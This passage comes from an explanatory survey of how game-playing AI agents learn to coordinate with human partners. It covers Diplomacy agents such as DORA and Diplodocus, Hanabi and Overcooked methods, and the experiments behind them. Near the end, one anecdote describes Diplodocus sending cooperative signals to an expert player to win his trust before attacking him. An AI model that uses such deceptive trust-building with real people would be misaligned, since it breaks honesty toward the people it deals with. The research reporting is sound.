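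DORA is better compared with an agent that used nearly the same learning method but started from networks trained on human games. That agent also kept drawing its candidate actions from the human-trained network during training. A single copy scored 36.3% ± 2.4% among six SearchBots, more than three times DORA's score. The learning method could therefore produce an agent that did very well among human-like players, but DORA lacked a starting point near human play.

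### Two hundred games with people

SearchBot and DipNet are only stand-ins for people. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human players, who ranged from beginners to experts. Four agents played 50 games each, and every game had one agent and six people. The agents were:

- DORA, which the researchers retrained from scratch with a newer network
- BRBot, which learned to respond as well as possible to a fixed imitation of human play
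- Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, which learned by human-anchored self-play with a weaker and a stronger pull towards human moves.

The players knew that each game included an AI agent, but all names were hidden, so they didn't know which player it was. This made it harder for them to gang up on the agent. The organisers found players through Diplomacy mailing lists and a website. They paid players by the hour instead of by results to discourage cheating by collusion. Players had five minutes for each turn, which probably favoured the agents somewhat.

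Games ended at a random time to keep them to a few hours. At the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912, the game had a 20% chance of ending immediately, rising to 40% from 1913. About 41% ($0.8^4$) of the games that reached 1909 should therefore have continued past the start of 1912. The players knew these odds but not the end date, and the agents had trained under the same rule.

For roughly the first 80 games, the contractor running them did not follow the rule, and too many games ended early, between 1909 and 1911. The researchers corrected this when they noticed it. All four agents had trained for the intended schedule, so the error gives no obvious reason to doubt the order in which they finished. But they played about two-fifths of the tournament under slightly different conditions from those they had trained for, with less time for slow strategies to succeed.

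| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank by Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, 39 of them human. The Elo rating adjusts for the strength of a player's opponents and for how good a country the player was given. The highest-ranked human came second, with an average score of 25% ± 6% over 13 games, and the lowest-ranked scored 1% over seven games. Two people had higher averages than any agent, but one played only two games and the other only one.

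DORA's score is close to parity. With a standard error of three points, its true average against these players could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 19%. The gap between DORA and Diplodocus-High is 14 points with a standard error of about 5, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 10-point gap between DORA and BRBot is about twice its standard error, which is fairly convincing. The differences among the other three agents are too small to show which was best.

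DORA was rated below 28 of the 39 ranked people, which looks worse than its score. Both figures can be right, because the ranking leaves out people who played fewer than five games and makes the adjustments described above. The exact rank doesn't mean much, because many of the human ratings are based on only a few games.

### What the experts noticed

Three Diplomacy experts judged anonymised games from the tournament. Their assessments give a better idea of what it was like to have DORA as a neighbour than the scores, which reveal little about it. Each expert received 28 games, seven from each agent with one for every country, and no two experts saw the same games.

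All three experts thought DORA was a poor player, and none rated its cooperation highly. The first was the least critical, saying that DORA seemed to make an effort and that some of the support orders it used as signals were quite good. But the same expert said it misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't seem to "account for vindictiveness over always playing best". In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. In another, as France, it attacked Italy when Italy was its only ally.

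The second expert wrote that DORA started conflicts without the support it needed to win them, and failed to help potential allies in useful ways. The third saw an occasional good support order among many bad ones, and noticed that DORA tended to attack too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

The comments about vindictiveness fit the concern that copies of an agent don't hold grudges as people do. The reviews aren't enough to confirm that this is why DORA misjudged people, but two experts who watched different games both described DORA as failing to foresee how its attacks would change other players' behaviour.

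When asked which agent they would most like to cooperate with, all three experts chose one of the Diplodocus agents. The first expert would still have loved to play in a game with DORA, because that would improve the expert's chances of winning outright.

### Bad cooperation or weak tactics?

DORA trained without any human games and still scored about as well as the average human player in the tournament, so an agent trained from scratch can function among people. Some of what it learned must carry over, such as how to defend a position, when a supply centre is open, and perhaps how to support another power's move when the map leaves only one sensible choice. But the same method did much better in the two-player game, where it beat the best players available.

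The difference in results is probably due in large part to cooperation, which the full game requires and the two-player game does not. But the seven-player DORA, a different agent trained on a much harder problem, may also have been a weaker tactician than the two-player champion. The third expert saw it make easily avoidable blunders "even when working alone", and the first criticised its openings and defence.

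An experiment from the original DORA work also suggests that tactics matter. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player agent from scratch without the double oracle, and one copy scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. After they trained it further with the double oracle, for a fifth as long, the score rose to 8.0%. The double oracle only helps an agent find better actions and contains no information about human conventions, so at least part of the low score came from overlooking good actions. Some of DORA's remaining shortfall may have the same cause.

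Poor cooperation does not always lead to a poor score either. Two of the experts also rated BRBot's cooperation as poor. The first said it signalled to everyone at once, which is much the same as signalling to nobody, and the third noticed that it sometimes used support orders to invite other players to take its own supply centres. BRBot still averaged 23%. Diplodocus-High had the highest score, yet the first expert rated its ability to cooperate as low and wanted to work with it least.

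SearchBot had similar faults, despite doing so well on the website. Gray and colleagues observed that when the other players had to unite to stop someone who was about to win, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who reviewed some of its games, thought it was largely to blame for another player's outright win in one of them. An agent with strong tactics can evidently be a frustrating partner and still finish well above average, at least when players are anonymous and can't recognize it from one game to the next.

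This makes it harder to attribute DORA's result to poor cooperation alone. If BRBot could reach 23% while cooperating badly, then DORA either cooperated much worse than BRBot or also played worse tactically. The experts' comments suggest some of both. The games between agents are still the best evidence that incompatible conventions played a part. Six DORAs worked together well enough to beat one SearchBot decisively, but one DORA could not do the same to six SearchBots.

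The 50 games that DORA played with people could help separate the two causes. One could count how often DORA's support orders matched the moves people made, and how often people's support orders matched DORA's moves, much as Anthony and colleagues did for agents playing copies of themselves. If few supports matched but DORA's moves elsewhere on the board were sound, that would point to a problem with conventions. If the supports matched but DORA kept losing centres it could have defended, its tactics would be at fault.

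## What does human data add, and how much of it is needed?

DORA was trained without any information about how people play Diplomacy, and recorded games are the obvious source of it. The simplest way to use them is to train a behavioural clone, which predicts the move a person would make. Clones learn human conventions quite well, but they usually play worse than the people they copy.

In Hanabi, a clone that predicts human moves relatively well can still play very badly. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained a clone on 1,858 two-player games in which people averaged 23.4 points out of 25. It predicted people's moves in unseen games better than any other method they tested under the same data limit. But with partners that imitate human play, it averaged 2.1 points and scored zero in at least half of its games. A Hanabi team loses all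 its points after three mistakes, so a clone that is usually right can still score zero. Its mistakes also lead to positions that rarely occur in human games, where it has few examples to copy.

More data doesn't always solve the problem. The Maia chess programs each learned from about 10 million games between players of similar strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest version, trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999, seems to play below that level except in very fast games. This is probably because strong players think ahead when they have time, while the network chooses moves without looking ahead. When Jacob and colleagues added a short search to this version, its accuracy in predicting those players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. With some of the settings that improved prediction,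 it also won more than 90% of games against the version without search.

SearchBot applied the same idea to Diplomacy. It usually considered about five likely actions for each unit a player had. To value a combination of actions, the program let its clone play all seven powers for two or three more turns and then estimated the final scores. Even with only two actions to choose from, SearchBot was far stronger than its clone. The two championship players whom Gray and colleagues invited played against six copies of SearchBot and, in separate games, six copies of each of two clones. They scored 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against SearchBot's own clone, but only 5.7% against SearchBot. They faced SearchBot last with each country, when they had the most practice.

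### Why a human starting point is not enough

Researchers have also combined human data with self-play in several ways. Bakhtin and colleagues compared these methods in a population test. They added each agent to a pool of eight others and drew all seven players for each game at random. The agents below all used the same type of neural network.

| Agent | How it used human games | Score (± 1%) |
|---|---|---|
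| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker anchor throughout self-play | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger anchor throughout self-play | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, with a fixed human network proposing moves during training | 20% |
| BRBot | Training against a fixed clone | 18% |
| DNVI | Human start, then free self-play | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Clone with search, like SearchBot | 14% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

DNVI started with networks trained on human games and then learned much as DORA did, but it scored only two points more than DORA, a difference that could be due to chance. DNVI-NPU did better because its training games kept using the original human network to suggest moves. An earlier version of DNVI-NPU had also done far better than DORA in games against six SearchBots. In that earlier work, Bakhtin and colleagues found that stopping training early made agents more effective against human-like opponents.

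In the attack-and-support game, an agent that starts near the human convention stays there because that convention is already an equilibrium. Human Diplomacy play almost certainly isn't one, so self-play keeps finding improvements and the agent drifts away from it. Each improvement changes what the agent's copies can expect from one another, which makes further changes worthwhile, and the reward does not favour changes that people would also make.

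Jacob and colleagues measured how far the agents had drifted from human play by checking how often an agent's most likely order for a unit matched the one a person gave. DORA's matched 29.1% of the time and DNVI-NPU's 37.8%, so using a fixed human network to propose moves did not prevent drift either. The problem also appears in Hanabi, where Dizdarević and colleagues found that training from a clone without a penalty produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

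BRBot avoids this drift because its training partners, six clones, never change, but it also learns to exploit mistakes that clones make and people don't. Gray and colleagues saw this with a simpler BRBot that looked only one turn ahead. Against six clones, it scored 69.3% and SearchBot scored 52.7%. But it scored 11.1% against six SearchBots, while a single SearchBot scored 17.2% against six BRBots.

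A clone's mistakes also distort an agent's judgement of positions. In Diplomacy, a group of players can sometimes hold a defensive line indefinitely if they give exactly the right orders. An agent that expects them to blunder will think the line is weaker than it is. One expert who reviewed the tournament against human players wrote that BRBot seemed to succeed mostly when its neighbours made severe mistakes. BRBot still scored well in that tournament, so training against a clone was evidently useful despite the overfitting.

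### A price on unusual moves

Jacob and colleagues proposed a planning method called piKL that improves on human play without moving too far from it. Each player maximises the same quantity as in human-anchored self-play, the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence from the human model $\tau_i$. The program finds such policies by repeating a calculation for all players at once. In round $t$, player $i$ chooses action $a$ with probability

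$$\pi_i^t(a)\;\propto\;\exp\left\{\frac{Q^{t-1}(a)+\lambda\log\tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1}+\lambda}\right\}.$$

$Q^{t-1}(a)$ is the average reward that $a$ would have earned against the other players' choices so far. The number $\kappa$ makes the policy less sensitive to differences in early rounds, when these averages are unreliable, and it shrinks towards zero. The rule then becomes

$$\pi_i(a)\;\propto\;\tau_i(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda},$$

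so each action's human probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with its value.

Suppose England can support either France or Germany into Belgium in a game without messages. The human model gives supporting France a probability of 90%, but supporting Germany would raise England's expected final score from 20% to 25%. For simplicity, the other players' policies stay fixed.

| England's order | Human model | Expected score | piKL, $\lambda=0.1$ | piKL, $\lambda=0.01$ |
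|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support France | 90% | 20% | 85% | 6% |
| Support Germany | 10% | 25% | 15% | 94% |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the extra five points multiply the odds of supporting Germany by $e^{0.05/0.1}\approx1.65$. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 1.65:9, so England still usually does what people usually do. With $\lambda=0.01$, the factor is $e^{5}\approx148$, and England nearly always supports Germany.

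$\lambda$ also determines how much better an unusual move must be for the agent to choose it as often as the usual one. For the two orders to be equally likely, the value of supporting Germany must exceed that of supporting France by $\lambda\ln 9$, which is 22 percentage points at $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.2 points at $\lambda=0.01$. A move that only one person in ten thousand would choose needs an advantage of about nine points at $\lambda=0.01$. The agent can therefore depart from a convention, but the more firmly people hold to it, the larger the gain must be.

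Jacob and colleagues proved that the divergence from the human model eventually falls to at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the reward. The guarantee is very loose. In the example, $D=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$ give a limit of 10, while the actual divergence is about 0.015.

They then tested piKL as a planning method for an agent whose networks had learned only from human games. With $\lambda=0.1$, it predicted people's orders about as well as the clone and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With $\lambda=0.001$, a milder pull towards human play, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy.

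Most of the strength came from planning, though. In a mixed pool of agents, the clone alone scored 7.9%, the $\lambda=0.001$ version scored 32.9%, and a similar agent that searched without an anchor scored 31.3%. In these experiments, the anchor mainly kept the stronger play recognisably human.

### Expecting different kinds of player

A single $\lambda$ treats everyone as equally attached to habit, but some people will change their plans for a small gain and others won't. Diplodocus uses an extension called DiL-piKL, short for "distributional lambda piKL". It works as follows:

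1. In each round of planning, the program draws a value of $\lambda$ for every player. A high value stands for a player who mostly follows human habits, and a low value for one who takes almost any improvement.
2. It applies the piKL rule with those values and samples an action for each player.
3. It updates the average rewards and repeats the process.
4. At the end, Diplodocus picks its own action from the policy it has computed for a low $\lambda$.

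During play, Diplodocus usually drew a value from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, and used 0.0001 to choose its own action. On the first turn it used higher values, including 0.01 for its own action, because this made its openings more varied and more human-like.

In the Belgium example, if France expects England to use $\lambda=0.1$, it will expect support 85% of the time. If it thinks England is equally likely to use 0.1 or 0.01, the two values used to train Diplodocus-High, it will expect support only about 45% of the time. France would then be less likely to risk its position on an order that England has a good reason not to give.

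BRBot's method is the special case of this method in which the agent's own $\lambda$ is zero and the other players' $\lambda$ values are very large, so the program computes a best response to the clone.

At 0.0001, the anchor hardly restrains Diplodocus's own choices. In the example, a gain of about 0.02 percentage points would make both orders equally likely. Diplodocus stays compatible with people mainly because it expects others to behave somewhat like people, which makes plans that depend on strange replies look unattractive. Its self-play training used the same planning method and fixed human model, so its value network also learned how positions turn out among strong players with human habits.

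Throughout training, Bakhtin and colleagues measured each agent's strength by playing it against six copies of HedgeBot, and its human-likeness by how well it predicted moves in about 630 human games kept out of the clone's training data. DORA and DNVI became less human-like as training went on. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves accurately, and it finished well ahead of the other two on both measures.

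The population test probably overstates Diplodocus's strength, because five of the eight agents in the standard pool also planned with DiL-piKL. In the tournament with people, both versions of Diplodocus again finished ahead of BRBot, but by margins too small to be conclusive. DNVI did not play in that tournament, so the evidence that an anchor works better than self-play that starts from human data but has no anchor comes from games between programs.

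### How few observations are enough?

Diplodocus's human model learned from a large archive of games, and most activities have no comparable record. But an agent may need much less data if it only has to find out which convention people use and can learn the rest by self-play.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with a method called observationally augmented self-play. Each agent maximises

$$J_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s),$$

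where $J_i$ is its expected reward in self-play and $\mathcal D_i$ is a small set of observations, each recording a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that someone in that role took. The second term rewards the agent for giving those actions a high probability. Unlike the anchor in piKL, it applies directly only to situations that someone has observed.

In their traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough for the agents to learn the correct side of the road. An agent trained only to imitate those 20 observations drove badly, because they contain almost no information about how to reach a goal or avoid a crash. Self-play can teach those skills without human data, over hundreds of thousands of simulated games. The agents needed the observations only to learn whether to drive on the left or the right, and in principle one clear observation could be enough for that.

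Lerer and Peysakhovich also tried a game in which a speaker sends one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. If each landmark has a different symbol, there are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ possible codes. Cloning worked for the speaker, which has only three symbols to learn. Even with hundreds of observations, it failed badly for the listener, which must also learn to move. When self-play was added, a fairly small number of observations was enough.

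Data helped in a different way in their hunting game, where two players earn 5 points each if they reach a stag together, or 1 point for gathering a plant alone. Ordinary self-play missed the convention of hunting together because hunting earns few points until the partner hunts too. With a moderate number of observations of a hunter, agents often learned to hunt, and earned more than agents that had trained together without data.

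Conditions in these experiments favoured the method because the partners were programs that already followed a stable convention, and nobody gained by departing from it. Lerer and Peysakhovich left games with partly opposed interests to future work. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) points out that the method also needs data that pair people's actions with the situations they were responding to.

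Hanabi is a harder test because players combine many conventions in one game. Dizdarević and colleagues collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website, but released only 1,858 and 1,221, respectively, for others to train on. To build stand-ins for human players, they trained clones on the full collection and then improved them through human-anchored self-play. Each agent below played 1,000 games with these stand-ins.

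| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Small set | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Self-play from scratch | None | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| Human-anchored self-play | Small set | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Best response to a clone | Small set | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Off-belief learning | None | 21.0 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.6 | 18.8 |

With two players, the best-response method closed about three quarters of the gap between the self-play score and the full-data score using less than 2% of the games. With three players, it closed less than half of the gap using a similarly small share. A few thousand games can therefore be very useful, but how useful depends on the game and the method. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, did better with two players than any method that used the small set. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that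 existing methods don't make good use of small human datasets.

Training against a clone worked better here than BRBot's record in Diplomacy might suggest. One reason may be that Hanabi partners share a score, so an agent gains nothing by waiting for its partner to make a mistake. The test may also have favoured the full-data agent, because its training partner and the stand-ins learned from the same games. Dizdarević and colleagues did not test any of the agents with people.

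*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) adapted a language model, Llama 3 8B, to choose orders in Diplomacy one unit at a time. The resulting agent scored 23.0% in a pool of five agents, ahead of the 20.8% scored by Cicero's strategy network, with neither agent searching ahead. Xu and colleagues report that it needed only 1.5% of Cicero's training data. This result is easy to mistake for evidence that a little human data is enough in Diplomacy.

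But that figure refers to games that programs generated for training, and Xu and colleagues estimated Cicero's share from the computing hardware it used. DipNet played the games that DipLLM learned from, and served as the model of human play when piKL calculated which moves DipLLM should prefer. DipNet had learned from a very large archive of human games. DipLLM overtook DipNet after training on only 100 generated games, which shows that a language model can learn quickly from a good existing model. It doesn't show that DipNet could have been trained without human data, or that people would find DipLLM a good partner.

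### Good habits, bad habits and changing habits

An anchor pulls an agent towards what people usually do, whether or not it is wise or kind. Diplodocus-High may have learned from human players to give little weight to cooperation. The expert who least wanted to work with it said that many great players of no-press Diplomacy also care little about cooperation. Researchers can choose whose habits to copy, as Gray and colleagues did when they trained SearchBot's clone only on players with above-average ratings, but skilled players may also be skilled at betrayal.

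The anchor also doesn't distinguish betrayal from any other move. If one person in ten would attack an ally in some position, an agent that always attacks there incurs a penalty of $\lambda\ln10$, which is about 0.02 percentage points of the final score at $\lambda=0.0001$.

In Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), *AI Finds A Way*, Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes a no-press game in which he played Austria and Diplodocus played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres. It then built fleets, which threatened Austria less than armies would, and repeatedly supported Austrian units where this had no tactical use. Zijlstra took these orders as an offer to work together and left Austria somewhat exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It had used human signals well enough to gain an expert's trust, even though those signals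 were unreliable.

Human data also comes from particular people at a particular time. All the Hanabi games that Dizdarević and colleagues collected follow a family of conventions popular on one website. An agent that learns those conventions may confuse someone who plays only with relatives.

The agents can also change conventions. Before facing Diplodocus, Zijlstra gave priority to his home centres when under attack. Now he pushes much harder for areas that are easier to defend, such as Scandinavia and Iberia, and looks earlier for alliances that will help him get there. He says this helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament.

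He still won't copy Diplodocus's full opening as Germany, which builds a navy early and leaves the western border weak. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he dislikes risking a game he might otherwise do well in. This is one player's account, and he worked with the agents' developers. But if other players make similar changes, a model trained on older games will gradually become a worse guide to how people play, and the agent will need new data.

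## Can self-play be redesigned to suit human partners without using human data?

Because human data is often scarce or out of date, researchers since 2020 have also tried to change self-play so that an agent that has never seen a person play still learns habits a stranger can work with. They have mostly tested their methods on Overcooked and Hanabi, where the players share a single score and so nobody gains by lying or breaking a promise.

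### Two games with a shared score

In Overcooked, two cooks work in a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and carry it to the serving area. Both earn 20 points for each soup. They move at the same time, cannot talk, and get in each other's way in narrow passages. Most experiments use the same five kitchens. One of them is a ring-shaped corridor, where the cooks collide unless both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise.

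Hanabi has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. The team tries to lay out each colour in order and scores a point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card restores a token. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero, although some experimenters let the team keep its points. Because hints are scarce, experienced players read more into them than their literal meaning. A colour hint might mean only "this card is green" or also "play this card now".

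Carroll and colleagues trained self-play agents for the five kitchens, and they did very well with copies of themselves. To estimate how the agents would do with people, the researchers cloned recorded human play to make a stand-in. The agents did far worse with the stand-in, and struggled to match even a plain clone paired with it. Some of that drop was inevitable because the stand-in was a weaker cook than the agents. But an agent trained with the stand-in did much better than the self-play agents, so the weak partner was only part of the problem. In the ring, for instance, self-play agents usually expected traffic in one direction and kept bumping into their partner until the partner gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting while their partner filled the other.

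Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. An agent trained with a human clone scored significantly more than the self-play agents overall. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best self-play agent in the other two. The gap was smaller than in tests with the stand-in, probably because people learned the agents' habits and worked around them, which a clone can't do. Tests with clones may therefore underestimate how well self-play agents score with people, though the person does most of the adapting in those teams.

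Hanabi agents failed more completely. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, found that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

### Other-Play: shuffling the labels

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduces its method with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they receive its reward. Otherwise, they get nothing. Nine of the levers have a reward of 1, and the last has a reward of 0.9.

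Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that score 1, because an agent's copies always choose the same lever and 1 is more than 0.9. But an agent from another training run has probably settled on a different one, so the two match one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. If both had chosen the 0.9 lever, the only one of its kind, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest joint score, $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

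$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\,J\big(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, $\phi$ shuffles the nine equal levers. Suppose the agent pulls the 0.9 lever with probability $q$. Its average score in training is then

$$0.9\,q^2+\frac{(1-q)^2}{9},$$

because two players who both choose among the nine shuffled levers match only one time in nine. The score is 0.11 at $q=0$ and 0.9 at $q=1$, and no value in between does better.

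The five colours in Hanabi are also interchangeable. The training program therefore shuffles them separately for each player before every game, so one player's red may be the other's blue. If an agent uses "red" as a code for "discard your first card", the code usually fails, and training removes it.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with each method. Agents from ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 with their training partners but 2.52 with separately trained agents. Other-Play barely changed the first score (23.93) and raised the second to 15.32. The researchers also trained agents to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard. Without Other-Play, this extra task raised the score with separately trained agents to 17.65. With Other-Play, the score reached 22.07. The prediction task seems to have helped by making agents rely more on what they knew about their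 cards and less on private signals.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. Two different people used each deck, one with each agent. In this small experiment, teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and those with the self-play agent 9.15. Teams lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept their points when they did. The Other-Play agent had the better result on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

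The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point. A good score with independently trained agents therefore doesn't guarantee a good score with people.

Comparing 15.75 with the scores of human teams is harder. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average of 17 for pairs of people on one Hanabi website, while the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released averaged 23.4. These averages depend on who is playing and how games are scored. They can also mislead because, as *The Hanabi Challenge* points out, people often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

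Shuffling labels does not remove every arbitrary choice. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a game in which two players choose a lever, see each other's choice, and then choose again. If they matched the first time, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Either plan works under any relabelling of the levers, but a player who repeats will fail with one who switches. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses part of this problem by having a program learn which changes to a policy leave its score the same, including changes other than relabelling. Agents trained with these transformations averaged 23.59 in Hanabi when paired with transformed versions of themselves.

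Other-Play also cannot discover which convention people use. In the attack-and-support game, the two roles are interchangeable, so every policy scores exactly 0.5 after random relabelling. Training therefore does not favour "South attacks", even if 90% of people play that way. People also coordinate using labels that Other-Play is designed to ignore. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both head for a famous landmark.

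### Off-belief learning: taking hints literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how an agent interprets what its partner has done. During training, the agent assumes that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, but that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on. It values its situation as

$$V(h)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid h,\pi_0)\,W(g,\pi_1).$$

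Here $h$ is what the agent has seen and done, and $g$ is a possible full history of the game, including the cards the agent can't see. $P(g\mid h,\pi_0)$ is the probability of that history if everyone had been following $\pi_0$, and $W(g,\pi_1)$ is the expected score from there if everyone follows $\pi_1$.

At the first level, $\pi_0$ acts at random, so its hint that a card is green shows only the card's color, not whether to play it. Hints are still worth giving because the agent expects its partner to use the facts well later.

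Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10, but Bob can decline to guess and take 0.5. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and take 1 point.

Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with their training partners. "On" means dog in some runs and cat in others, so when the researchers paired an Alice and a Bob from different runs, the pair scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise. Under off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as if Alice had switched it on at random. A guess would then score 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice can expect 0.5 from the light, 1 from ending the game and $10-5=5$ from removing the barrier, so she removes it. Agents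 from all ten runs found this solution and scored 5 with one another.

The assumption about the future matters as much as the one about the past. If Alice expected Bob to keep acting at random, she would have no reason to give up points to show him the pet, and would end the game for 1 point.

Hu and colleagues proved that this procedure has only one possible result for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed amount of randomness in how the agent picks its actions. Two laboratories using the same settings would in principle produce the same agent independently. The proof covers games in which players take turns. If two players act simultaneously, as in the attack-and-support game, several results are possible unless the designers treat one player as moving first.

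Purely literal play wastes information, so the researchers repeated the procedure. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 player had taken them, one who shares useful facts and avoids pointless moves. Level 3 builds on level 2, and so on. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, where losing all three lives counts as a score of zero.

| Training method | With a copy | With agents from other runs | With a clone of human play |
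|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 does worse than Other-Play when paired with copies of itself but much better when paired with the clone. Taking hints literally seems to be a fairly safe way to start with a human-like partner, and the higher levels add inferences that such a partner is likely to share. By level 4, the agent has about as much information about a card before playing it as the clone does. Hu and colleagues note that it still discards cards less predictably than people do and does not learn a new partner's habits during a game.

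In the later two-player test by Dizdarević and colleagues, only an agent trained on their full collection of human games did better than off-belief learning. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents that used human data scored higher with human strangers than did human experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. When the stranger was also an expert, though, the human experts were clearly the better partners.

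### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with beginners

Another approach leaves the arbitrary conventions in place and teaches the agent to cope with many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

1. The program trains 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play and saves three copies of each: one before any training, one from when it earned about half of its final score, and one at the end.
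2. A new agent learns to play as well as possible with all 96 saved partners. They no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Separate training gives the partners different conventions, and the unfinished copies give them different levels of skill. The unfinished copies proved essential. The table shows the average soups per game in tests with partners new to the agent.

| Training partners | With a clone of human play | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
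|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and unfinished | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Finished only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished only, with varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

An agent that has practised only with thirty-two experts, even ones with different habits, has never had to work with someone who stands still or wanders off, as human players often do.

In the main experiment, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a range of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group of 32 trained together, or an agent trained with a human clone. People also preferred it to all three, though the preference over the agent trained with a clone was barely significant ($p=0.047$). One participant said that some partners seemed to know they had to move out of the way, while others got stuck.

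The result shows that an agent can learn to cook well with people without training on human games. It is weaker evidence that human data is unnecessary. The competing clone had learned from only half of a set of five recorded games per kitchen, and more data might have made it stronger. Strouse and colleagues also used a second human clone, along with other test partners, to decide which agents to try with people, so human games had some influence on the design even though the final agent never trained with that clone.

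A varied population also leaves out people who want something other than the highest score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and cooks only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to the pot anyway, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits but had all learned from the same reward.

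In the five kitchens, increasing the population of training partners from 4 to 32 raised the score with the human clone from 8.4 to 10.6, but a further increase to 128 added only 0.2. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a game with many more ways to cooperate could need an impractically large population. One response is to choose the partners more carefully. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested an agent called CoMeDi with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. CoMeDi had practised with a set of deliberately different conventions, and it was the only one of four agents whose teams beat the average for people paired with an expert human ($p=0.045$).

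### One partner, billions of kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in their 2019 Overcooked paper that training an agent on many different layouts might force it to learn more general ways to cooperate. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their agent trains only with itself, but the kitchen keeps changing. Their program can generate up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ kitchens in which it is possible to make soup.

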